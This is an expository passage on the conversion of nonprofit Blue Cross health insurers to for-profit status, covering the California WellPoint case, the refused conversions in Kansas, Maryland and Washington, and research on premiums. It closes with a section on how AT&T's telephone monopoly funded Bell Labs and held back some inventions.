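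Yet the California plan had recovered without selling any shares. It earned $201 million in the first nine months of 1992, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Blue Cross Stock Sale May Raise Record $400 Million* (1992). Nonprofit plans elsewhere were not failing for lack of capital either. In 1993 a rating agency judged 53 of 64 plans to be in fair to excellent condition, and GAO blamed the problems of the weakest on bad management and on state rules that applied only to them. Judith Bell, co-director of the West Coast office of the campaign group Consumers Union, wrote in The American Prospect in 1996 that the recent history of nonprofit hospitals and insurers did not suggest a shortage of capital.

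Capital did help Blue Cross grow. Its 1993 share sale raised about two years of earnings at the 1992 rate. In 1996 its former subsidiary, WellPoint, bought two insurance businesses for a total of $467 million and expanded into other states. Schaeffer wanted a national company, and share capital made that much easier, but Californians could probably have had a solvent insurer without it.

### Selling shares without converting

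In 1992 Blue Cross set up WellPoint Health Networks as a for-profit subsidiary and moved most of its business there. WellPoint took over the *managed care* plans, which hold down costs by steering patients to chosen doctors and hospitals. The nonprofit parent kept some charitable programs and continued to process claims for Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people.

Early the next year Blue Cross sold the public about 18 million WellPoint shares with one vote each and kept 80 million with ten votes each. This gave Blue Cross about 98 percent of the votes and 82 percent of the claim on profits. Investors paid $28 a share, more than the $22 to $24 Blue Cross had expected, and the sale brought in $517 million.

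Blue Cross had raised capital and kept control without paying anything to charity. California law required a converting nonprofit to leave the value of its business to charity, for a purpose as close as possible to the original one (the *cy pres* doctrine). Blue Cross argued that it had not converted, because the nonprofit still existed and had sold only 18 percent of WellPoint. The state's Department of Corporations, which regulated managed care plans, accepted this argument and asked for no payment. But after talks with the department, Blue Cross dropped a plan to give its managers stock options.

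Phillip Isenberg, who chaired the Assembly's judiciary committee, responded with a bill to make Blue Cross pay. One of his aides complained that Blue Cross "wanted the best of both worlds", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Blue Cross Agrees to Pay $100 Million to Charity* (1993).

Blue Cross risked losing its name if it converted outright, because the national Blue Cross and Blue Shield Association owned the name and licensed it only to nonprofits. Bell wrote that trademark experts thought Blue Cross might be the most recognized brand in the country after Coca-Cola.

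### From nothing to $3 billion

| Date | Who made or approved the proposal | What charity would get |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1993 | Blue Cross | Nothing |
| August 1993 | Blue Cross and state legislators | $5 million a year for 20 years |
| April 1994 | Gary Mendoza, state corporations commissioner | At least $100 million that year, plus 40 percent of Blue Cross's WellPoint shares |
| Spring 1994 | Blue Cross | $125 million, plus 12 million shares worth about $325 million |
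| September 1994 | Blue Cross | All its remaining assets |
| September 1995 | Mendoza, together with a merger | $3.2 billion |
| May 1996 | Blue Cross and WellPoint, in the final settlement | About $3 billion |

The August 1993 deal would have given charity $100 million over 20 years, worth about $53 million at the time, assuming 7 percent interest. Blue Cross's stake in WellPoint was then worth $2.2 billion on the stock market, so charity would have received between 2 and 3 percent of the stake's value.

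Mendoza took office the same month and told Blue Cross in December that the deal was not enough. By May 1994 the department was preparing enforcement action. Consumers Union had opposed the plan from the start, and the California Medical Association and the nurses' association joined the campaign.

In June 1994 the national Blue Cross Blue Shield association dropped its requirement that member plans be nonprofit, because the plans were losing customers to for-profit competitors. Blue Cross of California could now become a for-profit company and keep its name, and three months later it offered to give all its assets to charity.

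Under the offer, Blue Cross's directors would have run the new foundation, set up under a section of the tax code that allowed it to contribute to election campaigns. Bell warned that the foundation could also pay for research that helped the insurer's business. Mendoza approved the plan only after Blue Cross agreed to bar political activity and loosen the charities' ties to WellPoint. New, independent directors got a majority on the board of the foundation that was eventually to receive most of the money.

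Mendoza's approval in September 1995 also covered a merger between WellPoint and Health Systems International, the owner of the health plan Health Net. In the Los Angeles Times' *Blue Cross Proposal to Create $3.2-Billion Foundation Gets State OK* (1995), Bell called the result "basically a victory". In December the merger collapsed in a dispute over who would run the combined company. The Los Angeles Times' *Health Giants’ Deal Off* reported that Mendoza insisted Blue Cross still had to fund the charities. WellPoint submitted a new plan in February 1996, and the conversion took effect on 20 May.

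The department asked for nothing in 1992 but later obtained $3 billion under the same legal principle. The main difference was a new commissioner. Governing's *Stinging the Blues* also attributes the outcome to Blue Cross's political mistakes. The company had insulted Isenberg by claiming he did not understand the market, and it had annoyed the governor by hesitating to join an insurance pool he was promoting. A remedy is fragile if it depends on who holds office and whom a company has offended. In 1995, California passed a law setting out how regulators should review such conversions.

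### What the business was worth

The rule that charity should get the full value of a business works only if regulators value the business accurately, and they had often got this badly wrong. They valued the health plan PacifiCare at $360,000 when it converted in 1984, and within a year its market value was $45 million. Some regulators counted only physical property and ignored the brand, the subscribers and the contracts with doctors, which are most of what a buyer wants.

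In 1991 Health Net estimated its value at $104 million. After the state rejected the figure, competitors, including Blue Cross of California, began bidding for the company. Health Net turned them all down, but it had to give its new foundation $300 million in cash and 80 percent of the equity.

Blue Cross wanted to value WellPoint by its share price of about $27, which made the whole company worth roughly $2.7 billion. Mendoza's department wanted to invite bids instead, and in March 1995 Blue Shield of California, a separate nonprofit insurer, offered $4.5 billion and then $4.8 billion. Blue Shield probably offered more in part because it was bidding to run the company, whereas the publicly traded shares carried only 2 percent of the votes and were priced as a claim on profits. Blue Cross's board rejected both offers, although Mendoza urged it to reconsider.

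Under the final settlement, WellPoint shareholders received $10 in cash and two-thirds of a new share for each old share, according to the Los Angeles Times' *WellPoint Shareholders OK Blue Cross Merger* (1996). The 80 million shares set aside for charity therefore became $800 million in cash and about 53 million new shares. WellPoint also paid for the nonprofit's remaining business, bringing the total to about $3 billion.

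Eighty percent of Blue Shield's bid would have been about $3.8 billion, so the charities may have lost as much as $800 million. But Blue Shield planned to convert to for-profit status itself as part of the deal, and nobody knows whether it could have completed the purchase.

The two charities' reported initial endowments can mislead about their eventual shares. Sullivan, in *Foundation*, put the endowments at $2.1 billion for the California HealthCare Foundation and $900 million for the California Endowment. But the HealthCare Foundation's job included gradually selling WellPoint stock, and the plan Mendoza approved in 1995 required the charity selling the stock to pass 80 percent of the proceeds to the other. If that rule applied to the whole $2.1 billion, the Endowment would end up with about $2.6 billion and the HealthCare Foundation with about $400 million.

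### Who gained afterwards

WellPoint's share price roughly tripled in the years after the conversion. In December 2001 it was $120, according to a newspaper article on the site of Consumer Watchdog, a critic of the company. The rise supports the complaint that investors got the public's company cheaply.

The foundations shared in the gain while they held the stock. By Governing's count, their endowments passed $4 billion even after they gave away more than $600 million. But the settlement required them to cut their voting share below 5 percent within five years, so they had to sell or transfer most of their stock while the price was rising. If they had kept all 53 million shares until December 2001, their stock would have been worth about $6.4 billion.

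A price can be fair on the day of a sale even if the shares later rise sharply. The charities could have done much worse, since Health Net's parent, which WellPoint nearly merged with, was trading at $21 a share that month. The forced sale is a better ground for complaint than the price, because it came from the insurers' wish to keep control and had nothing to do with fair value. The national association's rules limited how foundations could vote their shares in a Blue plan. WellPoint's charter and license were also meant to stop any "special interest", including the State of California, from gaining control, according to papers published by the FEC, the federal election regulator. The charities received most of the cash-flow rights in WellPoint but not the control rights that normally come with them.

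Anthem, another insurer that owned Blue plans, agreed to merge with WellPoint in a deal worth $15.5 billion. WellPoint executives stood to receive between $147 million and $356 million in bonuses and severance pay, according to KFF Health News' *WellPoint Health Networks Executives To Receive at Least $147M in Payments*. The merger valued WellPoint at about five times what the charities had received in 1996, but by then WellPoint had bought insurers in several other states, so the two figures are for different businesses. The merged company, now Elevance Health, had revenue of $197.6 billion in 2025.

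### The insurer's conduct and the charity's money

A nonprofit insurer's mission can mean how it treats people, including whom it accepts and what it charges, or it can mean the wealth it has built up with the help of tax exemptions and community support. The 1996 settlement kept that wealth for charity but gave up on holding the insurer to its mission in how it treated people.

The California Medical Association calculated that WellPoint's main managed care plan spent 73 percent of its 1995 revenue on care, compared with 96.8 percent at Kaiser Permanente, a large nonprofit competitor. WellPoint replied that nonprofits keep their accounts differently and that it had to pay independent sales agents. The association was not neutral, since its members resented the low fees WellPoint paid them. Even so, the gap is probably too wide for accounting alone to explain. The figures do not show that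 the conversion caused the gap, because they are from the year before the conversion and the plan had been screening applicants since at least the 1980s.

After 1993 the nonprofit parent kept some of its old work, covering about 300,000 people, mostly through programs such as one for children without insurance. In 1996 its remaining members, about 310,000, moved to WellPoint as well. Five years later, California Healthline's *Los Angeles Times Examines WellPoint’s Six-Year Recovery, Expansion* described a company with a history of keeping premiums ahead of medical costs. Schaeffer gave an ordinary business explanation, that premiums were rising because care cost more. WellPoint no longer had a charitable purpose that regulators could hold it to.

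The foundations could not replace a nonprofit insurer, partly because a grant cannot make an insurer accept someone with cancer. Their money was also limited. An endowment of $3 billion that pays out 5 percent a year provides $150 million. The parent's remaining programs had taken in about $400 million a year in premiums, or roughly $1,330 a person, so $150 million would buy similar coverage for about 110,000 people. Mark Smith, the HealthCare Foundation's first chief executive, pointed out that spending all $3 billion in one year would cover only 3 percent of California's health care bill.

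So the foundations paid for other things. In its first months, the Endowment made 147 grants worth $32 million, including some for home care for elderly Asians in Oakland and AIDS prevention among Los Angeles teenagers. The HealthCare Foundation authorized $35 million in its first year, some of it to improve managed care for elderly people with special needs, according to *New CA foundation authorized $35 million in program grants* (1998). The HealthCare Foundation still works on care for people with low incomes, and the Endowment reports assets of more than $3 billion.

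Selling the WellPoint stock may have cost the foundations money, but their income no longer depends mainly on one insurer, so they can support policies that would cost insurers money. This leaves them freer than Mozilla's foundation, which still relies on Google's payments. The Endowment signed the 2025 petition over OpenAI's charitable assets, according to the San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*.

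## Refused conversions, and what conversion did to premiums and coverage

When Blue Cross of California converted, the argument was mostly about how much charity should get. Between 2002 and 2004, regulators in Kansas, Maryland and Washington State refused to let their Blue plans convert on the terms proposed. Researchers can therefore compare insurers that share a brand and much of their history but differ in whether they gained shareholders. Managers in Maryland and Washington had argued, as Leonard Schaeffer had in California, that a regional insurer needs shareholders' capital, but after the refusals their plans had to operate without it.

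| Plan | Buyer | Offer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Kansas | Anthem | $190 million, plus $131 million from the plan's own surplus | Refused February 2002; state supreme court agreed in August 2003 |
| CareFirst (Maryland, Delaware and Washington, D.C.) | WellPoint | $1.3 billion, later $1.37 billion | Refused March 2003 |
| Premera Blue Cross (Washington State and Alaska) | None; it planned to sell shares to the public | No fixed price | Refused July 2004; state appeals court agreed in 2006 |

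### Kansas

The Kansas plan gave up its nonprofit status in 1992, when it paid about $75 million to charity and became a mutual insurer, which belongs to its policyholders. Anthem, a national insurer based in Indianapolis, agreed to buy it in 2001. The plan covered more than 715,000 people and had 67 percent of the market in the areas it served.

Kathleen Sebelius, the state's insurance commissioner, refused the sale mainly because she expected it to raise premiums. The Kansas Supreme Court's *Blue Cross & Blue Shield of Kansas, Inc. v. Praeger* sets out her reasoning, which relied on the underwriting margin, the share of premiums left after claims and running costs. An insurer that collects $100 in premiums and pays $93 in claims and $9 in running costs has a margin of minus 2 percent, and must cover the gap from investment income or surplus. The Kansas plan had run at minus 2 to minus 3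 percent for six years and hoped to break even by 2005. Anthem had earned 2 to 3 percent and wanted to match competitors that earned 4.5 to 5 percent.

Sebelius relied mainly on a PricewaterhouseCoopers study and assumed that Anthem would want a margin of at least 2.5 percent in Kansas by 2005. To reach it, Anthem would have to charge about 7 percent more than the Kansas plan would need to break even. Individuals and small employers would pay the increase, because large employers could shop around. That is presumably why the increase is larger than the change in margin. Anthem might have cut costs instead, but it already spent 11.5 percent of premiums on administration, compared with 9 percent at the Kansas plan.

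ThinkAdvisor's *Kansas Blue, Anthem To Appeal Acquisition Rejection* (2002) reported that Anthem would pay policyholders $321 million. Only $190 million of that was Anthem's money, and the rest would come from the plan's surplus, which already backed their policies. A review team estimated that the sale would add $248 million to premiums over five years, according to Managed Care's *Anthem Blocked In Bid To Buy BCBS of Kansas*. The insurers disputed that estimate. Policyholders voted for the sale even though, if the estimate was right, customers as a group would have paid more in added premiums over those five years than Anthem was contributing.

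In June 2002 a district judge overturned the refusal. The judge held that Kansas law did not allow an insurer to overcharge one group to undercharge another, so Sebelius was protecting some customers from a price they should already have been paying. The judge also noted that the commissioner had to approve any future increase and could reject it then. The state supreme court restored her decision a year later, holding that a takeover could be against the public interest even if the insurer met every legal minimum for surplus and premiums. The judge had a point about future increases, but a commissioner who had allowed the takeover might have found it hard to refuse a rate that merely made a loss-making product profitable.

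### Maryland

CareFirst was the nonprofit parent of the Blue Cross Blue Shield plans in Maryland, Delaware and the Washington, D.C. area. In January 2002 it applied to convert to a for-profit company and sell itself to California's WellPoint. Steven Larsen, Maryland's insurance commissioner, took over 100 hours of testimony and rejected the application. His office's report (Maryland Insurance Administration, 2003) is the most detailed public account of how a nonprofit's managers came to want a conversion.

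The original deal gave CareFirst's executives more than $68 million in bonuses and other payments. A buyer cares about its total cost, so paying managers more means paying less for the company, and here the price of the company was to go to charity. Schaeffer testified that WellPoint thought the bonuses inappropriate but that CareFirst presented them as a condition of the sale. An executive of Trigon, the rival bidder, testified that he had called them "greedy, stupid and illegal", though a CareFirst manager disputed that his words were so strong. When the parties revised the deal in January 2003, WellPoint raised its price by about the amount of the original payments.

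Maryland's legislature had meanwhile barred executives from receiving anything from such a sale except pay for continued work. The revised deal still included bonuses for staying two years, equal to the severance payments the executives had given up. They would also receive the bonuses if WellPoint dismissed them without cause. Larsen found that these bonuses broke the new law, which was enough on its own to stop the sale.

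He also found that the price was too low. Trigon opened with the higher bid, and CareFirst never asked it to offer more. CareFirst encouraged WellPoint to raise its bid, but stopped once the two bids matched. The bank that judged the price fair stood to earn $13 million, most of it only if it reached that conclusion. According to the Maryland General Assembly, independent valuations of CareFirst ranged from $1.7 billion to $1.8 billion, so the charities might have lost between $330 million and $430 million.

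Larsen then tested the claim that CareFirst needed more capital. CareFirst's consultants, Accenture, had identified $1.5 billion to $1.7 billion of strategic spending. Nearly $700 million was for buying a competitor's local business if another insurer tried to buy it. But CareFirst already had almost three times the market share of its nearest rival in Maryland, and antitrust law might have prevented such a purchase. Blackstone, the investment firm advising Larsen, calculated that without acquisitions CareFirst could pay for everything else it wanted and have $330 million to $528 million left. CareFirst's bank had reached a similar result before the bidding started.

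For-profit insurers had used shareholders' money in much the same way. Between 1997 and mid-2002, the listed companies that Blackstone examined typically issued shares to buy other insurers, not to pay for computers or new products. CareFirst was spending about $63 million a year on computers and new products, close to the $66.4 million average for similar nonprofit Blue plans. Its board therefore had to choose between growing by takeover and staying regional. Larsen concluded that CareFirst could stay regional and remain healthy for at least three to five years, but he declined to guess beyond that.

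### Washington State

Premera Blue Cross, which covered 1.2 million people in Washington and Alaska, wanted to become a listed company and had no buyer. It argued that shareholders would help it raise money for better services and technology (HeraldNet, *Ruling delayed for conversion of Premera*, 2003). Mike Kreidler, the state's insurance commissioner, heard 41 witnesses over 11 days and found that Premera was financially sound and could stay so without converting.

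Kreidler also rejected the conversion because he expected it to raise premiums for individuals and small employers in Eastern Washington, where Premera was strongest, and thought a national insurer would probably buy the new company despite its managers' promises to stay local. These reasons appear in Consumers Union's *Not in the Public Interest* (2013). The group opposed the conversion and helped pay for a study of its likely effects, but The Seattle Times' *State rejects Premera Blue Cross' for-profit plan* (2004) gives the same main grounds.

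Premera proposed to give its shares to charitable foundations but keep considerable control over them. It would have had the right to sue the foundations, and the groups they supported, over grants that harmed health insurers' interests. It also planned to restrict how the Washington foundation could vote and sell its shares, following the national Blue Cross association's rules. The California charities had accepted similar limits, but Kreidler held that the limits reduced the value of the gift and that he did not have to accept them.

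Alaska's insurance director, Linda Hall, refused the plan ten days later, with less hostility. The Alaska Division of Insurance's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Final Order* credits the proposal with "a potential for significant benefits". Hall left Premera free to submit a new plan that gave Alaskans some economic benefit and loosened Premera's control of their foundation. *Washington Blues plan loses its bid to go for-profit* (Kazel, 2004) reports that Premera was by then the only Blue plan still seeking to convert.

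### How the refused insurers fared

Evidence from all three states went against the claim that a Blue plan had to convert to survive. The Lawrence Journal-World's *High court blocks sale to Anthem* reported that Michael Mattox, chief executive of the Kansas plan, still wanted to join Anthem but told customers after the court's ruling that the company was in good fiscal condition. In 2002, while its application was pending, CareFirst increased its profit by 13 percent to $104 million and had 3.24 million members, according to the Maryland General Assembly. Premera weakened its own capital position by spending $31 million on trying to convert. Two decades later, all three plans were still in business without outside shareholders.

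The Kansas plan was losing money on its policies, which made it look the weakest, but its losses were small next to its reserves. A loss of 2 percent of its 2001 premiums would have been about $19 million a year, and its $286 million surplus could have covered that for some 15 years even with no investment income. The sale would have cut the surplus to $155 million immediately, and Sebelius expected Anthem to reduce it further, to between $90 million and $112.5 million.

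The survival of these three insurers does not prove that every plan could do without shareholders. Regulators refused the conversions partly because they had found the insurers sound, and might have allowed a failing plan to sell. All three were unusually strong in their home markets, and a small insurer with several larger competitors might have fared worse. Survival is also a low standard for a nonprofit insurer. CareFirst's managers had moved it away from its mission before they tried to sell it, and the refusal alone did not reverse that.

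Maryland's legislature therefore went further and passed a law that replaced 10 of CareFirst's 12 Maryland directors, regulated executives' pay and barred the company from trying to convert for five years. Replacing the directors put CareFirst's right to the Blue Cross name in doubt. A settlement let it keep the name and reduced the number of directors who had to leave from 10 to five, according to KFF Health News' *Judge Approves Agreement Allowing CareFirst To Continue To Use Blue Cross*.

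### What happened to premiums where plans converted

Sebelius and Kreidler were making forecasts, which economists could later check against the plans that did convert. Because health insurance was getting more expensive nearly everywhere, economists need to compare premium increases where a plan converted with increases where none did. Suppose a worker's monthly premium rises from $200 to $260 in a city whose Blue plan converts, and from $200 to $245 in similar cities whose plans do not. The estimated effect of conversion is the difference between the $60 and $45 increases, or $15 a month. This estimate is right only if premiums would have risen equally in both places without the conversion.

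Economist Leemore Dafny used this kind of comparison to study Blue plans that converted in 11 states, covering 28 local markets. An early version, *Does It Matter if Your Health Insurer Is For-Profit?* (Dafny and Ramanarayanan 2012), examined how conversion changed for-profit insurers' share of each market. A conversion raises that share by 60 points if the plan has 60 percent of a city's customers, but by only 10 points if it has 10 percent. Dafny and Ramanarayanan treated these increases as largely independent of local conditions. Their data covered a large national set of employers' health plans from 1997 to 2009, according to a passage quoted by The Incidental Economist, a health policy blog.

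They found no significant average effect on premiums, the share of people without insurance, or the share of premiums that insurers spent on care. The last result counts against Kreidler's prediction that Premera would spend a smaller share on care. But where the converting plan had a large market share, premiums rose significantly for employers that bought full insurance. (Many big employers pay their workers' medical bills themselves and hire an insurer only to handle the claims.) The final version, *Does It Matter if Your Health Insurer Is For Profit* (Dafny 2019), adds that rival insurers also raised their premiums in these markets.

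An invented example shows why market share matters. An insurer has 100 customers and makes $20 a month on each, or $2,000. If it raises its price by $20, it makes $40 on each customer who stays. In a city with many good alternatives, 60 customers leave and its profit falls to $1,600. In a city it dominates, only 20 leave and its profit rises to $3,200. A dominant nonprofit can forgo the extra $1,200 and keep its price low, which forces its competitors to keep their prices down too. Once the dominant insurer has shareholders who want the $1,200, it raises its price, and its competitors can raise theirs without losing customers to it.

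Dafny interprets the results to mean that for-profit insurers are more likely than nonprofits to use market power when they have it. Her findings support at least the direction of the forecasts in Kansas and Eastern Washington, where the plans were dominant. They also suggest that conversion would have cost customers most at the plans best able to survive without shareholders, because both effects came from a large market share.

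### Where the studies disagree

Earlier research was more reassuring. Hall and Conover (2003), in *The Impact of Blue Cross Conversions on Accessibility, Affordability, and the Public Interest*, found little evidence that converted plans had raised premiums faster than medical costs rose or had become much choosier about whom they insured. The most visible change was that the plans pressed doctors and hospitals harder for discounts. Hall and Conover saw no serious harm in statewide measures of affordability and access, but they warned that other states' experience could not predict what would happen in a particular state.

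Much of this fits with Dafny's results. She and Ramanarayanan also found no significant average effect, and a statewide figure combines cities where the Blue plan was dominant with cities where it was not. Comparing a converted plan with its local rivals would not reveal a price increase either, because the rivals raised their prices too. Hall and Conover were also writing when some of the conversions were only a few years old. Dafny's evidence is stronger on what happened where the plan was dominant, because she measured those markets separately and compared them with others.

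Coverage is harder to judge than premiums. Dafny found that more people enrolled in Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, in markets where the converting plan was large. This is consistent with families giving up private insurance they could no longer afford. *The impact of Blue Cross conversions on health spending and the uninsured* (Conover, Hall and Ostermann, 2005) examined the number of uninsured people, among other outcomes. That number does not change when a family moves from private insurance to taxpayer-funded Medicaid, so it can miss harm done by a conversion.

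Dafny's evidence also has limits. Higher premiums might have bought better insurance, and she called for more research on quality, innovation and how insurers choose their customers, according to the American Hospital Association's (AHA) summary. And 28 markets is a small sample for judging the effect of a plan's size.

### The defense of conversion

Supporters of conversion argued that larger for-profit insurers are more efficient, but the evidence that they have lower running costs is weak. Sebelius found that the Anthem sale would bring no significant economies of scale. In a case study of CareFirst, the Harvard economist Nancy Dean Beaulieu also thought savings from greater size were unlikely, and found that quality of care appeared to be lower in the kinds of plan that usually bought converting insurers. The harder bargaining that Hall and Conover described is better evidence for efficiency.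 Lower payments to hospitals can reduce premiums, but only if the insurer passes the savings on. Larsen asked WellPoint for the pricing data that would have shown whether it did, but WellPoint did not supply them.

Another defense of conversion was that nonprofit insurers already behaved like for-profit companies, so converting would change little except their tax status. CareFirst is an example. Its charter required it to provide coverage "at minimum cost and expense", but from 1997 its managers set profit targets and dropped unprofitable business. When it closed one of its health plans, several thousand members had to turn to Maryland's program for people whom ordinary insurers consider too risky. The board did not object, and it later chose to sell CareFirst without considering how the sale would affect its mission.

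If all nonprofit insurers behaved this way, premiums should not have changed when a plan converted. Dafny's results suggest that the claim is roughly right for plans with small market shares, which had to follow their competitors anyway, and wrong for dominant ones. Larsen heard from the heads of nonprofit Blue plans in Pennsylvania, who still subsidized some policies to keep them affordable. Schaeffer told him that such subsidies were unethical and that every product should make a profit. Nonprofit and for-profit insurers still differed, at least where the nonprofit was rich enough to have a choice.

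A stronger argument for conversion is that shareholders can remove managers who waste money, whereas the directors of many nonprofits choose their own successors. CareFirst's own record supports this argument. It subsidized the losses of medical practices that also treated its competitors' customers, and it wrote off $22.1 million on a failed claims system. Its board accepted management's explanation that the state was to blame for the company's weak results. When customers had earlier tried to sue the managers of Maryland's plan, the state's highest court refused to let them because the insurance commissioner was responsible for oversight. The commissioner did stop the sale, but only after managers had spent about five years turning the insurer away from its stated purpose.

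### Louisiana

In 2023 Elevance Health, the company formed by the merger of Anthem and WellPoint, agreed to buy Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Louisiana for $2.5 billion. The Louisiana plan was a mutual insurer, like the one in Kansas, so it first had to become a stock company, and its policyholders had to vote.

In August 2023, at the request of Louisiana's justice department, the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) sent a letter urging the state's insurance department to consider how the sale of Blue Cross Blue Shield of Louisiana to Elevance Health would affect competition. The companies suspended the deal the next month, after the state's attorney general raised concerns and lawmakers asked for a delay, according to Becker's *$2.5B BCBS Louisiana, Elevance Health sale on hold again*.

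Elevance and Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Louisiana tried again a few months later. The Louisiana Senate's *Oversight Report on the Proposed Acquisition of Blue Cross Blue Shield* (2024) lists public hearings for 14 and 15 February 2024 and the policyholders' meeting for 21 February. The insurer withdrew its plan and canceled the vote on the day the hearings were due to start, so Tim Temple, the state's insurance commissioner, never had to rule on the sale. Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Louisiana (2024) said the people it served needed "more time and information to understand the benefits". Elevance said it remained committed to the partnership.

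## Bell Labs: research paid for by a telephone monopoly

Bell Labs was the research arm of the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T), which paid dividends to shareholders, so unlike the Blue Cross plans it was never a charity. Its public purpose came from AT&T's bargain with government, in which the company kept a protected monopoly over most of the country's telephones in return for accepting regulated prices and a duty to serve nearly everyone. Brookings' *Happy anniversary, Alexander Graham Bell* traces this kind of bargain to the fact that a second set of wires and switches made little sense, so each area settled on one network, and its owner took on public obligations.

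AT&T ran a group of companies known as the Bell System. Local operating companies connected homes and offices, AT&T carried long-distance calls, and Western Electric made the equipment. Bell Labs, which opened in 1925, designed that equipment and did research. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) reports that in 1956 the group controlled 85 percent of the facilities for local calls and 98 percent of the facilities for long-distance calls, and that Western Electric made over 90 percent of the country's telephone equipment.

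Bell Labs was legally a nonprofit corporation, but this meant little because AT&T owned half of it directly and the other half through its subsidiary Western Electric. AT&T therefore held all the control rights and could have turned the Labs to other work whenever it liked.

### How a telephone bill paid for research

Rate regulation can make research almost risk-free for the company that pays for it. Suppose a telephone company has costs of $100 million a year and has invested $200 million, on which its regulator allows a 10 percent return. It may charge customers $120 million a year. If it spends another $1 million on research and the regulator approves, it may charge $121 million, and its customers have no other telephone company to switch to. If the regulator approves only half of the research spending, the company may charge $120.5 million, and its owners' return falls from $20 million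 to $19.5 million. A regulator can therefore make shareholders pay for research without forbidding it.

The California Public Utilities Commission had two accountants spend about two years tracing the Bell System's money. Its *Decision No. 90362* (1979) describes two channels of funding for Bell Labs. Local telephone companies paid AT&T a fee under the "license contract," which had existed in roughly that form since 1918, and received legal, financial and engineering advice and the results of research. Until October 1974 each company paid 1 percent of its adjusted revenue, and after that it paid a share of AT&T's actual costs. Western Electric paid for the design of specific products, which made up about 45 percent of the Labs' work.

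Each household paid only a small sum toward research at Bell Labs. For example, a hypothetical customer of Pacific Telephone, AT&T's Californian subsidiary, pays $20 a month, of which $17 covers the company's operating expenses and taxes and $3 goes to its investors. In 1977 the license fee was 2.08 percent of Pacific's operating expenses, or about 35 cents of this bill. Roughly 40 percent of the fee, or 14 cents, went to Bell Labs. A quarter of that, about 3.5 cents a month, supported basic research, meaning work to understand nature without a product in view. Across the country, this quarter came to some $55 million in the year to April 1976.

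Customers also paid for much of Western Electric's share, though no one labeled it as research. Western Electric recovered its development costs in the price of the equipment it sold to the local companies, which then charged customers for it. Riordan (2010), in *Resuscitating industrial research without monopoly money*, put the total from both channels at a few pennies of every dollar people spent on long-distance calls.

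### Whether customers should have paid

The commission's staff objected to the arrangement. They argued that Western Electric should pay for the research because it usually ended up in Western Electric's products, and they classed $153.9 million of the $218 million the local companies were funding as product-related. Makers of competing equipment agreed, since they had to recover their own research costs through their prices. Their best example was a set of studies mostly about Dimension, a Western Electric office switchboard. Telephone customers had paid about $7 million for those studies in two years.

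Morris Tanenbaum, an AT&T vice president, testified that if the local companies stopped paying, much of the research would probably end. Western Electric could not be expected to fund it, he said, because the work went far beyond what manufacturers normally support. Tanenbaum had an obvious interest in the answer, but he had also been a researcher at Bell Labs, where he built an early silicon transistor in 1955.

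The commission let only half the cost of the research into telephone bills, because it judged that the research was as likely to help Western Electric sell products as to improve the telephone network. It had no power to stop Pacific from paying AT&T the whole fee, so the other half came out of the profits of Pacific's owners, chiefly AT&T, which held about 90 percent of the company. Regulators in other states had also trimmed the fee. AT&T's research funding was very steady by the standards of competitive companies, but it depended on officials in many states continuing to accept that telephone customers should pay for research.

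### How large the Labs grew

Bell Labs employed 6,000 people in 1950, a third of them professional scientists and engineers. The staff grew to about 15,000 in the late 1960s and about 25,000 in the early 1980s, when the budget was $2 billion a year, or roughly $7 billion in today's money (Gertner, *What the Legendary Bell Labs Can Teach Us About Innovation*, 2026). In 1982, about 3,300 of the staff had doctorates (*Bell Labs Won't Have to Share Ideas as Much*, 1983).

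Most of these people did not do basic research. Noll (2015), in *Memories, A Personal History of Bell Telephone Laboratories*, recalls that only 10 percent of the Labs belonged to the Research Area, the part famous for prizes. The Californian figures give a similar share. If Western Electric's product work was 45 percent of the total, the license contract paid for at most 55 percent, and a quarter of that is about 14 percent. These estimates put basic research at roughly $200 million to $280 million of the $2 billion budget, with the rest spent on the ordinary engineering of a telephone system.

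### What the arrangement produced

The best-known product of Bell Labs is the transistor, a small solid device that amplifies and switches electric current and replaced the vacuum tube. In Riordan's account, the physicist William Shockley asked a new colleague, John Bardeen, in early 1946 why the group's attempts to build a semiconductor amplifier had failed. Bardeen suggested that electrons trapped on the material's surface were blocking the electric field. He and Walter Brattain were then free to study those electrons for more than a year without having to deliver a product. In November 1947 they made a chance discovery that led to the first transistor within weeks.

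In 1948 Claude Shannon, a mathematician at the Labs, published his theory of information, which determines how much a communications channel can carry. In 1969 researchers there began Unix, an operating system that became popular in universities even though AT&T was not allowed to sell it as a product. The solar cell, early lasers and the idea of a cellular network also came from the Labs. Its scientists have won 11 Nobel Prizes.

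Basic research was more likely to be profitable for AT&T than for most companies. The Bell System was so large and varied that a discovery in almost any branch of physics or chemistry might help some part of it, and AT&T could manufacture what its researchers developed and use it in its own network. Plastic insulation for telephone wires, for example, saved the company billions of dollars. Bell Labs also worked on radar and other military projects, which brought it new ideas and, later, a powerful ally in the Department of Defense.

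The telephone monopoly paid for this research, but the managers of Bell Labs chose to do it. John Mayo, a later president of the Labs, told Gertner that one could only speculate about why Mervin Kelly, who ran it after the Second World War, and Kelly's colleagues put so much into "the unknown". Telephone companies in other countries, many of them also monopolies, did nothing comparable. Kelly had hired Shockley and other young physicists during the Depression, when few employers had money, and gave them unusual freedom within the broad aim of better communications. Other managers could have spent the same income on shorter-term engineering without objection from regulators.

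### What AT&T held back

AT&T also decided which inventions the public would get. In early 1935 Clarence Hickman, an engineer at Bell Labs, had a working answering machine that recorded on magnetic tape. AT&T soon ordered the Labs to stop all research on magnetic tape, according to the legal scholar Tim Wu in Communications of the ACM. Managers feared that people would use the telephone less if their calls could be recorded. They thought businessmen might worry about recordings that contradicted a written contract, and AT&T estimated that about two-thirds of calls involved something obscene, indecent or ethically dubious. Magnetic tape came to America from Germany after the Second World War, and answering machines did not sell widely in the United States until the 1980s. Nobody outside the company knew of Hickman's work until a historian found his notebook in the 1990s.

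Many other inventions went unused. A federal investigation in 1934 found that the Bell System owned or controlled 9,255 patents and used 4,225 of them, or 46 percent. In the 1960s the engineer Paul Baran spent years trying to interest AT&T in packet switching, but AT&T thought the idea preposterous. Packet switching, which sends messages in small pieces, became the basis of the internet.

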